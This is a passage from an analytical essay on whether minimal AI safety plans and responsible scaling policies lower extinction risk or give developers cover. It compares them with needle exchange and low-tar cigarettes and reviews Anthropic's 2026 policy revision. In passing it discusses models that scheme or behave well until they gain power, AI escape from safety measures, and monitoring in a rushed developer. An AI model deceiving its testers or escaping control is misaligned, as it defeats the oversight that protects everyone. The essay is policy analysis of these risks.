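| 5% | 27.5% | 27.5% |
| 20% | 35% | 29% |
| 40% | 45% | 31% |

The plan does harm only if *s* is below 5 percent. Using 0 for values without the plan and 1 for values with it, and assuming the plan leaves *s* unchanged, the general condition for a plan to lower the total risk is

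*p*₀(*r*₀ − *r*₁) > (*p*₁ − *p*₀)(*r*₁ − *s*).

The left side is the benefit when the developer would have gone ahead anyway, and the right side is the harm when the plan leads it to proceed instead of stopping. If *s* is greater than *r*₁, this harm becomes a benefit, because the developer's project is less dangerous than what its rivals would do if it stopped. In the last row of the table, the plan lowers the total risk by 14 points, ten from making the project safer and four from getting a relatively careful developer to go ahead.

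A plan might also lower *p*. A company that writes down what it would need to do may discover that it can't, and Hobbhahn wanted company leaders to agree in advance on what evidence would make them pause. Nobody has measured the effect of safety plans on *p*, so people argue by analogy to other debates, such as whether needle exchanges encourage drug use or whether second-best policies weaken support for better ones.

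The value of *s* is just as contentious, since it depends on who stops. One of Hobbhahn's readers noted that the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a model roughly comparable to OpenAI's o1 nine weeks after o1 came out, and asked what good a well-aligned AI would do if someone else could soon build an unaligned one. A company that stops alone might therefore leave the world facing a risk of 40 percent. Suppose five companies are in this position, and each could follow a plan that cuts the risk to 30 percent. Each has a reason to proceed, even if stopping together until they could continue safely would bring the risk close to zero.

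Defenders of minimal plans usually consider a single company, while halt advocates consider all five. The two sides can therefore accept the same formula, and even the same estimate of *r*, and still disagree about whether a plan does harm. But a halt might not reduce *s* to zero, because it could collapse or end before researchers have solved the problem, and any takeover that followed would count toward *s*. For the undecided developer in the example, even a 6 percent chance of such a takeover would be enough to make the plan worth having.

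## Needle exchange and low-tar cigarettes as models for reducing AI risk

Harm reduction means making a dangerous activity less harmful without first requiring that it stop. Public health researchers have spent decades studying whether making drug use safer encourages it, a question much like whether a safety plan encourages an AI developer to go ahead. Needle exchange is the standard example, and at least one person who works on AI security while disapproving of the companies' conduct has taken it as a model. Advocates of halting AI development could respond by citing low-tar cigarettes, which health authorities once recommended but brought no clear benefit to public health.

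### Clean needles without a promise to quit

People who inject drugs can catch HIV or hepatitis C by sharing needles. Needle exchanges hand out sterile needles and syringes and dispose of used ones. Stacey McKenna of the R Street Institute, an American think tank, says exchange kits typically also contain alcohol swabs, containers for used needles, and cookers, in which people dissolve the drug. The economist Analisa Packham writes in *Syringe Exchange Programs and Harm Reduction* (2022) that nearly all American programs also offer condoms, HIV tests and referrals to treatment, and that over half supply naloxone, which reverses opioid overdoses.

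Needle exchange clients don't have to stop using drugs or promise to try. Drug Policy Facts' *Harm Reduction and Risk Management* quotes a definition of harm reduction as reducing the damage from drug use rather than drug use itself. A program that insisted on abstinence would turn away many of the people most likely to share needles.

Opponents say that handing out needles condones drug use. They may mean that the giver does wrong by taking part, whatever the consequences, or that the needles lead to more drug use. Hurley and Mattson (2025), in *White House Executive Order shifts federal approach to homelessness, mental illness*, report that in July 2025 American officials still allowed federal money to pay for naloxone and HIV prevention, but not for supplies that "facilitate drug use", such as syringes.

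Data can help test the claim that exchanges increase drug use, but they can't settle whether the giver does wrong by taking part. Packham suggests that exchanges might increase use because free supplies make injecting cheaper, clients may meet people who can get them stronger drugs, and opening an exchange may lead people to expect lenient policing. She describes total harm as the number of users multiplied by the average harm to each, which has the same form as the formula for the total risk from an undecided developer. An exchange that makes each injection safer could therefore still increase total harm if it led to enough extra injecting.

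### The evidence on infections and drug use

Studies fairly consistently find that needle exchange reduces HIV, though many are weak. Fernandes, Cary and colleagues (2017), in *Effectiveness of needle and syringe Programmes in people who inject drugs*, examined 13 systematic reviews covering 133 relevant studies. They concluded that exchanges reduce HIV transmission and risky injecting. But they judged only two of the reviews to have a low risk of bias, and the reviews included just four randomized trials.

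Wright and Tompkins (2006), in *A review of the evidence for the effectiveness of primary prevention interventions*, found that needle exchanges made hepatitis C less common among people who inject drugs, but that it remained very common. Hepatitis C spreads more easily than HIV, so a drop in needle sharing big enough to control HIV can be too small to control hepatitis C.

Needle exchange may also work best as part of a larger program. *Full participation in harm reduction programmes is associated with decreased risk* followed 714 drug users in Amsterdam and recorded both their use of needle exchange and their doses of methadone, a substitute for heroin. Neither was significantly associated with infection on its own. But people who took a high dose of methadone, and who either didn't inject or exchanged all their needles, caught HIV at 43 percent of the rate of people who injected and used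 neither service. For hepatitis C the figure was 36 percent, though the range of uncertainty just included no effect. Some of these full participants had stopped injecting, so the lower rates can't all be due to clean needles.

According to Packham, earlier research generally found no link between needle exchanges and increased drug use among existing or new users. She objects that these studies were small and relied on self-reported drug use. The journalist Zachary Siegel (2022), in *Blame Overdoses on Syringe Programs?*, quotes American health agencies as saying that new clients are five times as likely to enter treatment as people who don't use the programs, and three times as likely to stop using drugs. However, people who go to an exchange may already be more interested in quitting than those who don't.

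### Fewer infections, more overdoses?

Packham used HIV diagnoses and drug deaths rather than people's reports of their habits. She compared changes in 79 American counties where an exchange opened between 2009 and 2016 with changes in counties that had no exchange. In her preferred analysis, which controls for anything that affected a whole state in a given year, opening an exchange reduced HIV diagnoses by about 15 percent and raised opioid deaths by about 22 percent. If she is right, these exchanges did more harm than good, since they led to roughly one fewer diagnosis and two more deaths per 100,000 residents each year.

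Her finding that deaths rose is more robust than her finding that HIV diagnoses fell. She ran the analysis in 105 ways, and opioid deaths rose in all of them, significantly so in 76 by the usual 5 percent standard. HIV diagnoses fell in 95, but even by a looser 10 percent standard only 24 of the 105 estimates were significant. The size of the fall in HIV is also a little surprising, because injecting drugs accounts for only about a tenth of American cases on average, though for many more in places with heavy opioid use.

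Packham thinks fentanyl explains much of the increase in deaths. Fentanyl is up to 50 times as potent as heroin, and the increase came mainly from exchanges that opened from 2013 onward, when the drug was spreading in the United States. She estimated the largest increases in rural and poor counties, where treatment is harder to find. At one exchange in Portsmouth, Ohio, only 1 percent of clients accepted a referral to treatment. Arrests for opioid possession also rose by 13 to 28 percent after an exchange opened, which could mean more drug use or more attention from the police.

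McKenna suspects that the exchanges opened in response to fentanyl. It reached different places at different times, and people working with drug users who noticed it early had a strong reason to open an exchange just as deaths were about to rise. Packham checked that deaths had not been rising unusually fast before the openings, and she got similar results when comparing with neighboring counties. But if the exchange and fentanyl arrived at about the same time, deaths would have looked normal beforehand. McKenna adds that many of these early programs may not have had enough naloxone.

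McKenna and IDPC's *Needle and syringe programmes save lives* also object that exchanges are more likely to stay open where drug use is growing. If so, Packham's data would leave out places where the problem eased and the exchange closed. She found only two closures, so this probably explains little of the effect, although her records may have missed others.

By contrast, researchers at the University of Colorado Anschutz projected in 2026 that cuts to federal funding for exchanges could raise overdose deaths among people who inject drugs by up to 6.9 percent over five years. But this projection came from a simulation, so it depends on the researchers' assumptions about what exchanges do.

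County Health Rankings' *Syringe services programs* seems to strike about the right balance. It rates the evidence on HIV as strong and lists reduced drug use and fewer overdose deaths only as potential benefits. Packham has not shown that exchanges kill people, but her work makes it harder to assume that a measure that works against one danger will be harmless when a new danger appears.

### The cigarette that passed the test

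In the 1950s, researchers showed that smokers were more likely to get lung cancer, and that tobacco tar caused cancer when painted on the backs of mice. Many smokers quit, but most couldn't or wouldn't. Health authorities reasoned that cigarettes delivering less tar would probably cause less cancer, and in the 1960s they endorsed low-tar brands. The US National Cancer Institute's *Risks Associated with Smoking Cigarettes with Low Machine-Measured Yields of Tar* (2001), a review usually known as Monograph 13, calls this reasoning valid. The approach failed because the new cigarettes didn't deliver less tar to smokers.

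Official tar figures came from a machine that took a two-second puff once a minute. Manufacturers put tiny holes in the filters, so the machine drew in air along with the smoke. The National Cancer Institute's question-and-answer page on its review, *Monograph 13*, reports that average tar per cigarette fell from about 37 milligrams in 1954 to 12 in 1998. But to get their usual nicotine, smokers took bigger and faster puffs, smoked more cigarettes, or covered the holes with their lips or fingers, often without realizing it. In one study, as many as 58 percent of people who smoked filtered cigarettes blocked the holes. Tar and nicotine come in a fairly fixed ratio, so smokers who got their usual dose of nicotine also got their usual dose of tar.

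The manufacturers knew this. One company's tests in the 1970s showed that smokers got as much tar and nicotine from light cigarettes as from regular ones. A company could advertise less tar and still give smokers all the nicotine they wanted. In a CancerNetwork article, David Burns, the review's senior scientific editor, called the result "the perfect cigarette" from the industry's point of view.

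Manufacturers aimed low-tar cigarettes at smokers who were thinking of quitting. Suppose that 10 out of 100 smokers would have quit, but low-tar brands persuade five of them to keep smoking (the numbers are invented). That leaves 95 smokers instead of 90, so total harm rises unless smoking becomes more than about 5 percent safer for each of them. The National Cancer Institute found no good evidence that low-tar cigarettes made smoking safer.

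This took a long time to discover, partly because some of the early evidence was favorable. People who smoked filtered or low-tar cigarettes got less lung cancer than other smokers, but they were often more worried about their health and may have been more likely to quit or cut down later. Many studies also compared people who smoked the same number of cigarettes a day, which hides the harm if switching makes people smoke more. Measured tar fell sharply between two large American Cancer Society studies conducted more than 20 years apart, yet smokers' risk of lung cancer rose, even after researchers allowed for how much and how long people had smoked.

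Later reviews suggest the new designs may have made cigarettes more harmful. According to Tobacco in Australia's *12.8 Construction of cigarettes and cigarette filters*, the US Surgeon General concluded in 2014 that design changes since the 1950s had increased smokers' risk of adenocarcinoma, a type of lung cancer. There wasn't enough evidence to say which changes were responsible. CancerNetwork's *Review Suggests FDA Should Tighten Regulations on Filtered Cigarettes* describes a review by Min-Ae Song and colleagues, who thought the holes in the filters plausibly contributed, because they affect how tobacco burns and how smoke reaches the lungs.

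The companies had also studied changes that might have helped, such as filters that removed particular poisons and a palladium treatment that reduced carcinogens in the smoke. But they publicly denied that smoking caused disease, and they couldn't advertise a safer cigarette without admitting that their existing ones were dangerous.

### How AI writers use the two cases

*AI Security is Harm Reduction*, a short essay by someone who works on protecting AI systems, compares AI security to needle exchange. In the early 1990s, AIDS activists in Philadelphia began giving clean needles to people at a long-established drug market. Needles counted as illegal drug equipment, so the police arrested many of the activists before the city got a legal exemption. The essay predicts that AI companies will build self-improving systems whether or not anyone approves. It doesn't condone this, but concludes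 that "if its going to happen anyway it might as well be secure".

This perplexes the author's friends and family, and sometimes the author too. The essay uses the comparison to defend one person's choice of work and doesn't claim that secure self-improvement would be safe enough. The author hopes that mathematical proofs about software could stop an AI from escaping and help with some parts of alignment, but that would still leave the problem of giving the AI the right goals.

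Critics of the AI industry are more likely to bring up tobacco. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) recalls a December 1953 meeting where cigarette executives decided to respond to the cancer findings by calling for more research. He argues that AI companies instead flood the debate with possible future dangers. If so, they have already admitted that their technology could be dangerous, so they don't face the obstacle that kept tobacco companies from selling a safer product.

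### Testing the comparison

| Feature | Needle exchange | Low-tar cigarettes | Minimal AI safety plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who bears the harm | Mostly drug users and people they might infect | Mostly smokers | Everyone, including the developer |
| Consent | Clients choose to come, though addiction limits their choice | Addicted smokers chose the brand, on misleading information | Most people have no say |
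| Measuring and correcting the outcome | Researchers can count infections and deaths | Machine readings misled people for decades | Developers can test their models, but may be unable to undo a takeover |
| Who provides it | Mostly publicly funded programs that don't sell drugs | The manufacturer | Often an outside author, but the developer has to carry it out |
| Worst failure | More infections or overdoses, but a program can close | Many deaths, but people survive to learn from them | Permanent loss of control, or extinction |

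A minimal plan most resembles needle exchange when its author is independent of the developer and honest about the remaining danger. It is more like low-tar cigarettes when it relies on the developer's own tests and lets the developer decide how to respond to the results. Both health cases differ greatly from a minimal plan in who bears the harm and how bad a failure could be.

Much of the moral appeal of needle exchange comes from protecting the person who takes the risk. A minimal AI safety plan helps a developer take a risk with everybody else's lives, so it is more like advice to the operator of a reactor that nobody can shut down. Such advice is useful, but it doesn't amount to permission to take the risk.

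People who had no part in choosing a plan can't consent to it, but its author can at least avoid misleading them. Staff at a needle exchange don't tell clients that heroin is now safe, whereas the word "light" on a cigarette packet suggested that those cigarettes were safer. Buck Shlegeris's 2023 talk was closer to needle exchange once he had added the preface calling the plan's risk unacceptable. Someone who reads Hobbhahn's list of precautions without his caveats could easily overestimate how safe the plan is.

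The most worrying parallel is with smoking machines, because low-tar cigarettes did well in machine tests but performed differently when people smoked them. Shlegeris's plan faced the same difficulty with models that behave well only until they have real power. A developer could unintentionally cause a milder version of this problem by adjusting a model until it passes a test, without checking whether the danger the test was meant to detect is gone. Restricting and checking models, as Hobbhahn recommended, is a partial defense because it doesn't assume that a model that behaves well is safe. But the developer still has to judge whether the restrictions would hold against a more capable system.

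Developers might also compensate for better precautions, as smokers did for low-tar cigarettes. If monitoring makes a powerful model seem manageable, a company may give it more access or start building the next one sooner. That would undo some or all of the reduction in risk. This is a guess about how companies behave, but it is a reason to ask how developers will respond to each precaution, as well as how well it works.

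A plan to reduce harm can fail even if its author is independent of the industry. About 82 percent of the money for American needle exchanges comes from public sources, and the people who hand out needles don't earn more when their clients inject more. Hobbhahn and Shlegeris both worked outside the large AI companies, so they resemble needle exchange workers in this respect. The health authorities of the 1960s were also independent of the tobacco companies, and they were right that less tar would mean less cancer, but their advice failed because they relied on manufacturers to provide the less harmful product. An outside author can make the same mistake by recommending sound precautions to a company that has reasons to adopt them formally without carrying them out. Google DeepMind's plan has the further weakness that the company wrote it for itself.

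Keeping a distance from the developers can also do harm. *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community* warns that a campaign to shame AI companies, like those against oil companies, would do the most damage to the companies most susceptible to shaming. Less careful rivals might then take the lead. People who believe this have a reason to stay on good terms with the more careful companies, even though doing so makes them less like needle exchange staff and more like advisers to a cigarette manufacturer.

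A county can try a needle exchange on limited evidence, see what happens, and close it if it does harm. The low-tar mistake lasted for decades, but people were still alive to discover it, whereas a failed handover to superintelligence might leave no one alive. This is a strong reason not to go ahead with a handover, but it is not a reason to prefer going ahead without precautions, because a developer with no plan also gets only one attempt.

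The National Cancer Institute wanted clear scientific proof before anyone told smokers that a product was less harmful, because addicted smokers would use the claim as a reason to put off quitting. For AI, how much evidence a safety plan needs depends on who is considering it. Modest evidence is enough for a company that is certain to proceed, unless the plan leads it to take bigger risks. But a company that is still undecided, or an official who could stop it, is more like a smoker thinking of quitting. Anyone who presents a safety plan to them should have much better evidence that it works and should tell them how much risk would remain.

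## Responsible scaling policies and the charge of giving developers cover

A few researchers, mostly outside the large AI companies, developed responsible scaling policies in 2023 as a realistic safety proposal that developers could adopt without waiting for governments. Advocates of a halt to AI development replied that companies would use the policies as cover for racing. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023. In February 2026, it dropped its commitment to pause.

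### Promises with conditions

METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) sets out the general idea of a policy for "scaling", which here means making AI models more capable. METR, then called ARC Evals, tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and it credits Paul Christiano with much of the design. Under an RSP, a developer names the abilities that would make a model too dangerous for its current protections, and regularly tests its models for them. If a model has one, the developer must strengthen its protections before going further. If it can't do that quickly, it pauses.

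One of METR's examples is a model that could guide a would-be terrorist through making a biological weapon. The developer would have to make sure that no user could get this help and that nobody could steal the model. If it couldn't prevent misuse, it couldn't let anyone use the model, including its own staff. If it couldn't prevent theft, it would have to stop developing more models with this ability until its security was good enough. For AI that could cause human extinction, METR thought adequate protection might depend on scientific advances nobody could schedule. A policy might then commit the developer to an indefinite pause.

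Anthropic's policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely modeled on American rules for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. The company placed its models at the time at level 2. Level 3 was for models that make catastrophic misuse substantially more likely than a search engine or textbook would, or that show some ability to act on their own. Anthropic had not yet defined level 4. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, the company called its commitment to pause "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy.

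The commitment had an exception. METR suggested that a developer might continue if it thought its rivals' progress posed an unacceptable risk and it had exhausted every other way of preventing this, including intensive lobbying for regulation. It would then have to tell its employees, its board and the government that its own work was no longer safe. According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's exception at first applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version on, it applied if a rival was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protections. The exception was in a footnote, so a casual reader could easily think the promise was unconditional.

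### Why the authors didn't simply ask for a pause

The people who developed these policies thought the danger was serious. Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea, wrote in *We're not ready* (2023) that the world would pause immediately if it were up to him. He put the risk of a world run by misaligned AI at 10 to 90 percent if developers built sufficiently advanced AI soon and on roughly their current course. His ideal pause would be global, cover chips and algorithm research as well as large training runs, and possibly last for decades.

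He was much less sure about campaigning for it, because the campaign might produce only a partial pause. Researchers might move to countries without a pause, or governments might ban large training runs while chips and algorithms kept improving, so that progress would speed up sharply when the ban ended. A conditional pause seemed likely to attract wider support. Someone who thinks dangerous AI is decades away can agree to stop if tests reveal a danger, since they don't expect the tests to reveal one.

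Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had helped draft the company's policy, made a bolder case in *RSPs are pauses done right*, arguing that anyone who wants a pause presumably has some condition in mind for ending it and could campaign to have that condition written into the policies. He also thought companies and governments would give up possible future profits more readily than present ones, so it made sense to get their agreement before the strictest rules applied.

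In Hubinger's best case, companies adopt the policies voluntarily and governments then turn them into law. Meanwhile, researchers learn to inspect a model's inner workings well enough to rule out deception. By the time a model might be able to take over, the law requires its developer to pass this inspection, and a developer that fails cannot proceed until the science improves. Until researchers invent the inspection, the policies openly leave that requirement unspecified. Hubinger worried that the plan could fail at any step.

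Christiano was more reserved in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*. He guessed that very good policies, carried out effectively, might cut the risk tenfold, but added that people could reasonably object to calling it "responsible" when private companies cause a 1 percent risk of extinction. He expected the policies to make regulation easier, and said he would have significant reservations about them if he thought they made it harder.

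### The objections of 2023

Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour accused companies of using Christiano's responsible scaling policies to "safety-wash scaling". Safetywashing, by analogy with greenwashing, means using safety language or low-effort safety measures to look more careful than one is. A company can safetywash with an idea that its inventor proposed sincerely. But Leahy and Alfour also blamed the inventors, because many safety researchers loudly endorsed the policies while keeping quiet about their belief that AI development should stop.

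Critics objected in particular to METR's description of the policies as a compromise. In its original post, *ARC Evals responsible scaling practices*, METR presented them as "a pragmatic middle ground" between people who wanted measures such as a moratorium and people who thought it was too early to worry. A month later, METR revised the post to say that the policies should appeal to both groups and that it did not intend them as a substitute for regulation. A footnote explains that some readers had worried METR would seem to prefer conditional pauses to an immediate pause, even if an immediate pause could be global and reliable.

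In a comment on *Lying is cowardice, not strategy*, Christiano said that he had never hidden his views, and he called the post misleading and needlessly adversarial. Karnofsky said publicly that he would pause the world, which is the kind of admission Leahy and Alfour wanted. So the charge of concealment doesn't fit either of them well. Policymakers may still not have known their views, because a legislator was more likely to hear of a company's policy than to read its designers' blog posts.

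ControlAI started in October 2023, shortly before the British government's AI summit at Bletchley Park. Its *Campaign to prevent an international endorsement of further scaling* says that responsible scaling policies would let companies make AI more powerful "without limits or guardrails". This is an exaggeration, since the policies did contain limits, though the companies set these themselves. The campaign also presents 10 to 25 percent as all the major companies' estimate of the chance of human extinction, although *Taking control* (2023) attributes that figure to Amodei alone.

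ControlAI claims credit for keeping an endorsement of scaling policies out of the summit's final statement, and for the prime minister's refusal to use the term. It may well have influenced the wording, but *On the UK Summit* reports that the biggest companies all published substantive safety policies under pressure to do so. The campaign therefore seems to have had more effect on what the policies were called than on whether companies adopted them.

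Simeon Campos of SaferAI, an AI risk management organization, made the most detailed criticism in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (2023). He thought the policies fell short of standard risk management because they set capability thresholds but no limit on the risk itself. For example, Anthropic described one danger as "unlikely", which could mean 1 in 10 or 1 in 1,000.

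Campos asked some forecasters and safety researchers for the yearly chance that a level 3 system would cause human extinction, and got estimates above 1 percent and as high as 5 percent. Anthropic has applied its level 3 protections since May 2025. Humanity's survival since then is weak evidence against these estimates, because even a 5 percent yearly risk would leave about a 93 percent chance of surviving the first eighteen months.

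He also attacked the exception for reckless rivals, which he called the "white knight clause", arguing that every company thinks of itself as one of the good ones and so could use it. He wanted to rename the policies "Voluntary Safety Commitments". He also wanted each one to begin with a notice that it was not a basis for public policy, and to link to the measures that would be sufficient.

Hubinger replied that he, too, considered the existing policies insufficient. He thought the real disagreement was whether adopting them would make better laws easier or harder to pass. Campos thought governments would have too little time to replace a weak law with a strong one, but Hubinger expected AI's growing economic importance to give them many more chances.

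A simple calculation shows how much depends on this. Suppose the risk is 10 percent with no policy and 1 percent with a policy that developers keep, which is the tenfold cut Christiano hoped for. If there is an even chance that developers abandon the policy when it becomes expensive, the risk is

0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 10% = 5.5%.

Suppose that governments might otherwise have passed an equally effective law, but the policy reassures them enough that they don't. Without the policy, the risk would have been 7.3 percent if the law had a 30 percent chance of passing, and 3.7 percent if it had a 70 percent chance, so the policy helps in the first case and does harm in the second. On these assumptions, the policy is worth having only if developers are more likely to keep it than governments were to pass the law. If the policy instead makes a good law more likely, as Christiano and Hubinger expected,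 it helps in both cases.

### What Anthropic changed

The new version of Anthropic's policy, 3.0, took effect on February 24, 2026. Williams and Freund, who wrote for the Centre for the Governance of AI, describe the main changes:

| | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Protections not ready in time | Anthropic pauses, unless the exception applies | No commitment to pause |
| Security against theft by the most capable states | Anthropic's own commitment for more capable models | A recommendation to the whole industry |
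| AI that can automate AI research | Anthropic must make the case that it has reduced the risk to an acceptable level | A recommendation that developers make a strong argument for safety, at a higher threshold |
| Rivals with weaker protections | Anthropic starts strict and may relax | Anthropic starts less strict, and tightens if others do or if it has a clear lead |
| Level 3 protections already in use | Required | Still required |

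Anthropic replaced the old commitments with promises to publish a list of nonbinding safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the overall risk from its models. These reports also cover models used only inside the company if Anthropic thinks they add significant risk. The security standard in the second row is the level Hobbhahn asked for in his short-timeline plan. He considered it one of the few things essential for avoiding catastrophe, and Anthropic is no longer willing to promise it on its own.

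Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025, led the revision and gave his own reasons for it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He had pushed for the change for about a year. He thought Anthropic would reach the next thresholds too soon to have the protections its policy seemed to require. The company's leaders saw a reasonable probability of crossing those thresholds within two years, and he saw no plausible way to stop state-backed thieves by then without pausing, perhaps for years. If Anthropic paused alone, he expected some rivals to treat the pause as an opportunity.

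The commitment also gave Anthropic an incentive to misjudge its models. If it declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have to stop or slow down, at enormous cost. Karnofsky didn't think the company had made any unreasonable judgments, but he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the dangerous abilities or that the protections were on track. Koessler and colleagues had warned that numerical limits on risk could create the same temptation.

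Karnofsky argued that a developer can end up in what he calls the grey zone, where it can't show that a model is safe but can't convince anyone else that it is dangerous. Anthropic switched on its level 3 protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk from biological and chemical weapons was low. Nine months later, after much work, including a large randomized trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky thought that a company that paused in the grey zone would mostly appear to be raising a false alarm. METR's exception had depended on a developer being able to announce that AI was now plainly dangerous, and he no longer expected that to be possible early enough to be useful.

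These are good reasons not to make such a promise, but less convincing reasons why nobody should have relied on it. Karnofsky writes that a substantial voluntary pause was never a core goal of the policies. But in 2023 Anthropic singled out its commitment to pause, and he accepts that the company is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. Anyone who supported the policies in 2023 because they would stop a developer at the dangerous point was relying on the part Anthropic has now removed.

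According to the retrospective *Have we already lost?*, some researchers' 2024 plan for surviving advanced AI relied on voluntary conditional commitments as the leading way to buy time for AI-assisted safety research. Its author, who was involved in METR's original post on responsible scaling policies, now thinks the policies are unlikely to buy that time. Other companies had adopted looser policies, many of which never mention withdrawing a dangerous model, and Anthropic had then loosened its own.

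Williams and Freund disliked the new version of Anthropic's responsible scaling policy at first but came to see it more favorably. They thought it was better for Anthropic to drop its promise to pause and explain why than to keep the promise and either fall behind or use the exception later. They had already doubted that the company would pause. They still worry that it will mostly be judging its own work, and that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the new reports.

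### Testing the charge

A responsible scaling policy could easily provide some cover and some constraint. A company using its policy as cover would be expected to cite it to resist regulation, weaken it when it became costly, or use it to attract staff and investors. Evidence that the policies constrained companies would include delayed releases, safeguards that developers would otherwise have skipped, or laws that borrowed provisions from the policies.

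The best evidence that the policy gave Anthropic cover is the 2026 change. The promise was easy to keep while the higher thresholds were far away, and the company withdrew it when its leaders thought they might soon reach them. Campos had predicted in 2023 that companies wouldn't carry out ambitious policies without government intervention. But a company acting purely in its own interest could more simply have kept the popular promise and used the exception when necessary. Anthropic gave up the promise while it was still good publicity, which fits Karnofsky's explanation better than a plan to deceive.

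The evidence on staff and investors is weaker. On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, *The MisAnthropic Statement* accused the company of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" while racing to build self-improving AI. The Center for AI Safety announced in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) that it had signed, and later said in its newsletter that it had led the effort. By then more than 1,000 people had signed, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks's *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (2026). The share sale raised over $81 billion, so a reputation for safety could have been worth a lot of money.

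The statement's signatories also accuse Anthropic of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges". It is fair to say that Anthropic weakened them, but it did not do so quietly. It lists the versions of the policy on a public page, and Karnofsky defended the biggest change at length on the day of its release. The signatures also do not amount to support for a halt. Nate Soares and Max Tegmark signed, but so did the person behind the online character Beff Jezos, whom *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) associates with e/acc, a movement that wants faster AI development. The signatories share a distrust of Anthropic's reputation, but the statement gives no evidence of how much of that reputation came from the scaling policy.

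*Have we already lost?* says that the safety community invested heavily in Anthropic, partly as a place to pioneer voluntary commitments, and that the company now employs most of the field's talent, weighted by skill. This suggests that Anthropic's responsible scaling policy helped it recruit. But people also joined because of the company's commercial success and because safety researchers were leaving OpenAI, so how much the policy contributed is unknown.

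On regulation, Leahy and Alfour say that people racing to build AI used the policies against them in conversation, though we have only their word for this. The laws that followed count somewhat in the policies' favor. Williams and Freund report that company frameworks of this kind served as a foundation for California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and European rules, so Christiano was at least partly right that voluntary policies would help legislation along. But Karnofsky thinks much of the most promising regulation amounts to requiring developers to have such a policy, and that none of it comes close to requiring ambitious protections or a pause. Legislators have copied the documents more than the conditions that were supposed to stop a dangerous project, and nobody knows whether they would have passed something stronger without the policies.

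The clearest evidence that scaling policies constrain developers is Anthropic's use of classifiers, separate AI systems that block attempts to trick its models into helping with chemical or biological weapons. Karnofsky believes the company would not have become as good at this without something very like its scaling policy. The work involved many departments with other priorities, and it had to continue even when the classifiers annoyed customers by blocking harmless requests. A published goal made it hard for any one department to ignore the problem. Staff who wanted to loosen the protections also had to consider how they would explain this in the next public report.

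Karnofsky works for Anthropic and is married to its president, so he is not neutral. But his account is specific and includes results unfavorable to the policy. He is unsure whether the classifiers were worth the effort. He also thinks the policy's focus on preventing model theft may have distracted from more ordinary security work.

In April 2026, according to Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*, Anthropic withheld its model Mythos from the general public because of the model's hacking ability and gave it only to selected corporations. Two months earlier, the company had dropped its commitment to pause, and Williams and Freund note that version 3.0 of its scaling policy had removed the references to cyber operations. The delay shows that Anthropic will sometimes restrain itself when it is alarmed, but it is poor evidence that the scaling policy was the reason.

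The policies seem to have changed what Anthropic did when the required protections were difficult but achievable. They did not hold when following them might have required a long pause. This outcome is close to both what Karnofsky says he wanted from the policies and what their critics feared. A halt advocate can accept that the classifiers against weapons requests are useful and still point out that they do nothing about a misaligned superintelligence, the case that most needed a pause.

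### How far the authors are responsible

METR and Christiano did not control how Anthropic used their idea, so it would be unfair to blame them for the company's decision in 2026 or for everything its executives said about a moratorium. But an author's choices about a proposal, such as its name, its exceptions, and how it describes the remaining risk, can make it more or less useful as cover.

An author who foresees a misuse and could prevent it with one sentence has little excuse for omitting that sentence. By this standard, METR's record is mixed. It promoted the phrase "responsible scaling", which even Christiano thought might be the wrong name, and it suggested the exception. But it also said from the start that a developer using the exception must admit that its work was no longer safe, and it clarified the post within a month when readers raised the concern that responsible scaling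 policies could substitute for regulation.

A company may drop such warnings when it writes its own version of a plan. Anthropic put the exception in a footnote, and Christiano's remark about a 1 percent risk of extinction was in a post of his own. A company could likewise adopt the precautions in Shlegeris's or Hobbhahn's plan but omit the judgment that the remaining risk is unacceptable. Shlegeris and Hobbhahn could then object publicly, but they couldn't make the company restore the warning.

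The objection applies less strongly to minimal plans than to scaling policies. A scaling policy sets the conditions under which a developer may continue scaling, so a company that meets them can say it has been responsible. A minimal plan needn't give such permission, and one as bleak as Greenblatt and Larsen's roadmap would do little to reassure investors.

Campos's suggestions from 2023 would also help people who write minimal plans. He wanted each company to separate what it would do alone from what would be enough, and to promise to do the latter if all its major rivals did too. Version 3.0 partly does this by listing recommendations for the whole industry separately from Anthropic's own commitments. The revision that removed the pause therefore also made it easier for a legislator to see that, by Anthropic's own account, its voluntary measures are not enough to keep the risk low.

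## Safety researchers inside a reckless developer and the charge of complicity

Every safety plan needs people inside the company to carry it out, and at some companies hardly anyone may want to. In *Ten people on the inside*, Buck Shlegeris (2025) imagined a rushed developer where only ten employees seriously worry about misaligned AI. The company occasionally talks about AI risk but doesn't take seriously the possibility that its own models are scheming. A halt advocate might ask why the ten work there at all, since they are helping to build the thing they fear, and the company can point to them as proof that it cares about safety.

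### What ten people could do

Shlegeris found this situation "scarily plausible". He contrasted it with a much more careful developer that wants less than a 1 percent chance that its AI escapes in the first year of use, and less than a 5 percent chance even if the AI tries hard to get around the safety measures. The ten researchers could not hold their company to that standard.

Ten safety researchers inside a reckless developer would do the same kinds of work as a responsible developer, on a smaller scale. They would gather concrete evidence of danger, put in measures that make an AI escape less likely, and try to produce a model that people could trust with further safety research. But they can continue only as long as the company finds it easier to tolerate them than to fire them. Their measures therefore have to use few resources, and Shlegeris sometimes pictured them with 3 percent of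 the company's computing power. The measures also can't slow other teams down, because the company will drop any that do. For example, it might tolerate a system that reads records of what AI agents did the day before, but not one that makes engineers wait for approval.

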